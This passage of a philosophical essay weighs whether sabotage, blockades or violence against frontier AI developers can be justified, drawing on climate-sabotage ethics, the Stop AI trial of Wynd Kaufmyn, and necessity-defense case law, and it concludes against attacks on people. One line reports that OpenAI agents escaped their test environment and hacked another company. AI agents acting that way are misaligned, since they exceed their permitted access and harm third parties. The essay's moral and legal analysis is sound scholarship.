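Arridge concludes that sabotage is pro tanto justified insofar as it is an effective and proportionate defense of oneself or others. Danger to bystanders, higher fuel prices for the poor, or a political backlash could still make a particular act wrong.

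The third premise is hard to dispute, because all the main theorists of self-defense agree that culpable wrongdoing is sufficient for liability and disagree only about whether it is necessary. But an excused racer isn't fully culpable, and may not be culpable at all, so the argument doesn't transfer directly to AI. Someone could replace "culpably" with "responsibly", as McMahan would, but then the argument loses the support of Ferzan and anyone else who thinks only culpable people are liable. A saboteur who accepts the duress plea therefore needs a more controversial theory than Arridge does.

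Arridge considers a similar excuse for oil companies. The excuse is that people are less responsible when their situation limits their options, and an oil company operates in an economic system that makes it costly to stop drilling. Arridge replies that the largest companies helped to build that system, partly by lobbying against green legislation, and are therefore "doubly culpable". The companies also knew about the danger early. They funded some of the first climate research, then used the results to plan for exploration in a melting Arctic and to raise their rigs above the rising sea.

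Arridge's reply works best against an AI company that helped start the race and then fought regulation, because that company is in the same position as the oil companies. It works less well against a company that joined later and has lobbied for a binding law, which can more fairly say that others created its situation. But that company still chose to join, so the reply weakens every developer's excuse to some degree.

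The premises also omit the usual necessity condition, which Arridge thinks is too strict. Suppose you can stop a culpable attacker either by hitting them hard, which will almost certainly work, or by tickling them with a feather, which would work only because they happen to be extremely ticklish. Arridge thinks a strict necessity condition would permit only the feather, and replaces it with an "efficacy" condition that accounts for what the victim knows and how likely each method is to work.

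The example doesn't really require this change, because a method that the victim has no reason to know about was never an alternative. Everyone knows about elections, lawsuits and marches. They may be less likely to work than sabotage, but then we should ask McMahan's question of whether the extra harm from sabotage is proportionate to the extra safety. Without that test, an efficacy condition would let people burn down a laboratory when a petition had nearly as good a chance of closing it.

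Arridge describes two ways sabotage could work. Destroying equipment stops the harm the equipment was doing, and the threat of further destruction discourages investors. Both are less promising against AI companies. A wrecked pipeline carries no oil until someone repairs it, but a company that loses one data center may be able to move the work to another. Investors who fear sabotage in California can put their money into laboratories elsewhere.

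### Manson's five conditions

Manson adapts five conditions from just war theory and tests them on the case of Jessica Reznicek and Ruby Montoya, who in 2017 claimed responsibility for damaging the Dakota Access Pipeline and its construction machinery. One activist group estimated that they caused $6 million of damage and delayed the oil by two months. Courts sentenced Reznicek to eight years in prison and Montoya to six.

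The first condition is just cause, which a threat to basic human rights can meet. Manson thinks the case is strongest if someone can trace particular deaths to particular emissions, and weaker if the emissions only raise the risk. Every case for AI sabotage is the weaker kind, because no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe of the kind the saboteur fears.

Sabotage must also have a reasonable chance of success, because "futile defense is no defense at all". Damaging a pipeline cannot stop climate change, so Manson considers two other ways to meet this condition. Preventing that pipeline's own emissions may be enough. The same activist group estimated that the two women had stopped 30 million barrels of oil, although producers may have sold much of it later or moved it by another route. Alternatively, the act may be a necessary part of a larger strategy that has a good chance of succeeding.

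The smaller goal makes much more sense for carbon, where each barrel left in the ground does a little good, than for extinction. Suppose the leading company is one month ahead of its closest rival and sabotage sets it back by two. The rival then builds the first dangerous model, one month later than the leader would have. If the rival is less careful, the saboteur may have made catastrophe more likely. To justify the sabotage as part of a larger strategy, the saboteur would have to show that it makes a law or treaty more likely, and there is little evidence of that.

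On proportionality, Manson compares the $6 million in damage with the cost of the whole pipeline, $3.78 billion. The damage was less than a sixth of 1 percent of that. The political harm is harder to measure, since sabotage might turn people against the cause or give governments a reason to restrict protest. Manson warns against giving unpopularity too much weight, because activists whom people now admire were often unpopular too. But he thinks an act is wrong if it clearly does more harm than good to the cause. He thinks Just Stop Oil's soup protest in front of Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* was probably wrong for this reason, since it defended nothing and the backlash was easy to predict.

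Manson holds that the necessity requirement makes sabotage a last resort. Reznicek and Montoya said they had first tried hearings, petitions, boycotts, hunger strikes and civil disobedience. Manson allows that an imminent threat may leave no time for these steps, but says that people should rely on politics if a project is years away and public debate could still change it. Most AI projects fit that description fairly well.

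The fifth condition is discrimination. Soldiers may target combatants but not civilians, and Manson argues that activists may target property but never people.

### The objection from democracy

Even a saboteur who meets all five conditions may be imposing a private opinion on everyone else. Manson takes this objection seriously, because in a democracy people who disagree are supposed to accept the result of a fair procedure. He replies that no majority may authorize the violation of basic human rights. An activist who defends the right to life relies on a value that nobody may reject, unlike one who defends a controversial view about animal rights.

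This is a good reply when people disagree about values, but the disagreement about AI is mostly about facts. Everyone agrees that companies may not kill people, but they disagree about whether AI companies are about to. A saboteur who puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent is forcing that estimate on neighbors who put it at 1 percent, and who can reject his estimate without rejecting anyone's right to live. If most of the neighbors come to share it, they can probably pass a law, which would make sabotage unnecessary.

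The objection that resisters should accept democratic decisions is a little too simple, because legislatures can ignore a worried majority for years, especially when companies lobby them. Most of the people an American laboratory may endanger also live in other countries and have no vote in the United States. A farmer in Kenya hasn't lost a fair vote about OpenAI, so the objection is weaker against a foreign resister than against a Californian. But these failures of democracy don't make the farmer's estimate of the danger any more accurate, and a saboteur who acts alone is still deciding for eight billion people without their votes.

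### Who pays for a protest

Lai and Lim defend some sabotage for a different reason, which is that it can burden the right people. They compare two Australian campaigns. In 2019 Extinction Rebellion occupied transport hubs in three cities to draw attention to the climate, disrupting the lives of commuters, schoolchildren and recent migrants. Frontline Action on Coal blocked a coal mine's trains and machinery, and the mine's contractor sued five of the activists for 375,000 Australian dollars. Extinction Rebellion was more civil, but Lai and Lim think the coal campaign was fairer because most of the burden fell on companies that caused the problem and profited from it.

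The duress plea barely weakens this argument, unlike Arridge's. Lai and Lim think people can acquire responsibilities by benefiting from an unfair arrangement, even innocently. A developer that profits from endangering the public can therefore hardly complain of unfairness when a protest costs it money, however good its excuse. The argument supports blocking an AI company's own doors rather than a highway. It counts against damaging a data center that also serves hospitals, because patients would bear burdens that the company should bear.

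But even if it is fair for someone to bear a burden, that doesn't show that anyone may impose it. It may be fairest for a town's richest resident to pay for a new bridge, but that doesn't permit the neighbors to take the money from the resident's safe. Lai and Lim accept this limit and claim only a pro tanto justification.

They also answer the complaint that sabotage is coercive while civil disobedience respects other people's judgment. Many mining companies have known about the damage for years and show no remorse, so there is little point in trying to persuade them. Civil protesters want the state to coerce those companies. Protesters have a better chance of persuading AI developers, or at least of holding them to what they have said, because Altman and Amodei have publicly described the danger and looked for ways to slow down together.

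Frontier AI has so few developers that protesters can easily tell who is responsible. Arridge cites an estimate that 100 companies are responsible for 71 percent of greenhouse gas emissions over recent decades, while a lawsuit that seeks to freeze frontier AI names only five companies. But the small number also makes it harder to argue that sabotage is necessary, because legislators and judges can identify the developers too, and a law covering five companies is much easier to enforce than one covering every coal mine and cattle farm.

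Protesters also can't choose very well which of those developers to slow. Activists in San Francisco can easily reach OpenAI and Anthropic, but not a laboratory in China or a secret government project. They would slow whichever companies are closest and least guarded, which may not be the most dangerous. A rule that binds only one side has the same problem, but a legislature could at least make its rule conditional on what other countries do.

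The possibility of extinction makes it easier to argue that damaging property is proportionate, since hardly any amount of equipment is worth more than everyone's lives, but it is not evidence that breaking the equipment would save anyone.

### The trial of Wynd Kaufmyn

The Stop AI blockade took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed, so it can't have prevented much work. It worked better as persuasion, because it led to what the group called the first chance for a jury of ordinary people to consider the threat of extinction from AI.

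The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business* (2026) gives the prosecution's account. Officers told the protesters that they were on private property but could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. They refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain. One of them was Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years.

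She and two other defendants readily admitted to KQED that they had obstructed OpenAI's business. They wanted to use the trial to put the danger on record. In November 2025 a member of their defense team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage at a San Francisco theater, but a court quashed it in December. When Kaufmyn's trial began, she said that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would argue a necessity defense and still hoped to call Altman as a witness.

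In June 2026 the jury convicted her on four misdemeanor counts: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that Judge Michael Begert later dismissed the interference count, which Mishaan said was "because of first amendment issues". Kaufmyn received a 14-day sentence and had to serve seven days of it, starting August 14. She was also ordered to stay at least 20 yards away from OpenAI's headquarters, and could work off her fines with 128 hours of community service.

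It is unclear whether Begert let the jury consider the necessity defense. The AI researcher Stuart Russell testified for Kaufmyn, which suggests that the jury heard something about the danger. The Israeli news site ynet reported in *"הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026) that the jurors were not convinced that the danger justified breaking the law. But a judge can admit expert testimony for a narrower purpose, such as showing that the defendant was sincere, and a reporter might describe almost any protester's conviction that way. Neither the prosecution's announcement nor Gazetteer SF's report on the sentence mentions a ruling on the defense.

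If the jurors considered necessity, the verdict means that 12 people who had heard from a leading expert still thought Kaufmyn should have moved to the sidewalk. If they didn't, they decided little beyond what she had already admitted.

Kaufmyn told Gazetteer SF that she and other organizers were shifting their focus from AI executives to the politicians in City Hall, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies". The change was sensible, and a judge would have told her something similar about legal alternatives.

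### Why courts usually reject the plea

The necessity defense allows defendants to argue that they had to break the law to prevent a greater harm. In *United States v. Schoon*, a federal appeals court explained in 1991 why protesters can rarely use it. The defendants had obstructed a tax office in Tucson and splashed it with fake blood to protest American spending in El Salvador. The court required them to show that they had chosen the lesser evil, that the harm was imminent, that they reasonably expected their act to avert it directly, and that they had no legal alternative.

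The court then ruled out the defense for all "indirect" civil disobedience, in which protesters break a law other than the one they object to. It held that a policy Congress has lawfully adopted doesn't count as a harm for this purpose. Obstructing a tax office also doesn't stop the policy, because only Congress can do that. And protesters always have a legal alternative, because they can ask Congress to change its mind.

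*Schoon* didn't bind the court that tried Kaufmyn, since she faced state charges, but California's necessity defense also requires an emergency and the lack of an adequate legal alternative. Her case was weak on both. She told KQED that she saw a credible risk of extinction within one to three years, but even one year is a long time for an emergency. She could also have protested legally from the sidewalk. And it is hard to claim that chaining the doors of an empty office prevented any harm.

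As a result, the kind of blockade that is easier to defend morally is harder to defend legally. A brief symbolic blockade is fairly easy to defend morally because it leaves the decision to other people, but for the same reason it fails the legal test of directly averting a harm. A blockade that stopped a dangerous training run would fit the legal defense better, but the protesters would have to show that they were morally entitled to stop it.

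Courts are more sympathetic to people who prevent a specific harm. In Minneapolis, three volunteers were acquitted after using their cars to shield a pro-Palestinian march from traffic. Unicorn Riot's *Car Marshals Protecting Pro-Palestine Protest Acquitted in Minnesota Court* reports that the judge found "a direct, causal connection" between breaking the law and preventing the harm. More surprisingly, protesters were also acquitted after entering the lobby of an arms manufacturer in Northampton to demand that it stop supplying Israel. They had argued necessity, according to World BEYOND War's *L3Harris Protesters Found Innocent of Law-Breaking*, a report by their supporters.

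Climate activists have had mixed results in court. In 2008 an English jury acquitted six activists who had damaged the Kingsnorth coal power station and argued that burning coal there would damage more property around the world. In the United States, the Valve Turners shut down four pipelines from Canada in 2016 and planned to plead necessity. Manson reports that only the Minnesota court allowed them to. The prosecution appealed that decision and lost. The Climate Disobedience Center's *Reflections from the Minnesota Valve Tuners Trial* recounts that, a few days before the trial, the judge severely restricted the evidence and witnesses the defense could present. The judge then acquitted the defendants before the jury could hear their experts. One defendant, Emily Johnston, told Common Dreams (2018) that she was glad the court had acknowledged that they didn't damage the pipelines, but "heartbroken"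 that the jury never heard the warnings about the climate.

None of these verdicts settles whether the defendants acted rightly. The Minnesota acquittal was about damage, not about whether climate change justified the protest. The *Schoon* court treated legal alternatives as available however unlikely they were to work. That may be a good rule for courts, which would otherwise have to let each jury reconsider foreign policy or energy policy. Morally, though, an alternative counts for less the less likely it is to work, and a petition that no legislator will read hardly counts.

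For AI, four nonprofits are now testing one legal alternative in court. In November 2026, they sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business (Nagle, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*, 2026). Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment and hacked another company's platform. OpenAI discovered this only days later. The suit may well fail. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reports that lawyers doubt whether anyone can sue to stop an AI catastrophe before it happens.

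As long as the suit has a reasonable chance of succeeding, it weakens the claim that only a blockade or sabotage is left. If judges dismiss it because no private person may sue over a future catastrophe, protesters could fairly say that the courts had closed one of the alternatives they were expected to try, but they would still have legislatures, elections, strikes and boycotts.

### Attacks on people

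On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home. Stop AI, whose own campaign is nonviolent, had said publicly in November 2025 that Kirchner had assaulted a fellow member and that it feared he might get a weapon to use against employees of AI companies. Kirchner has said he no longer belongs to the group.

The case against such attacks holds even if some people at an AI company aren't innocent. If a company's work really will kill people, most accounts of liability imply that the executives who direct it are liable to some defensive harm, even if they have an excuse. But a fire at an executive's house also endangers family members, neighbors and firefighters, who aren't liable on any account.

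Proportionality doesn't rule out every attack either, since few people would call one death excessive if it would certainly prevent millions of others. Manson thinks killing would almost always be disproportionate in practice, because it would terrorize the public, encourage other killers and give governments a reason to restrict civil liberties. He also thinks it would almost never be necessary, since environmental destruction nearly always depends on machines that someone could disable instead. That is a reason to target equipment rather than people, but it doesn't show that attacking either would work. Manson also says that if attacks on property couldn't be separated from attacks on people, he would reject all sabotage, because it would legitimize murder.

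The argument for violence against AI developers fails mainly on the conditions of necessity and success because, as Yudkowsky argues, the people who do the work are too easy to replace. Arridge's efficacy condition is looser than the usual necessity condition, but it still permits harm only if the harm works. The duress plea also counts against an attack. A developer's claim that rivals would carry on without it is a doubtful excuse for racing, but if rivals would carry on, killing the developer's staff would be pointless.

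Some philosophers defend a wide right of self-defense, under which even blameless people can be liable to be killed. To apply that right to an AI executive or engineer, they would still have to show that this person's work would lead to a catastrophe and that nobody else would finish it. They would also have to show that no law, lawsuit, strike or other less harmful method could stop the work in time, and that killing the person wouldn't raise the danger. Nobody has shown these things about anyone who works on AI.
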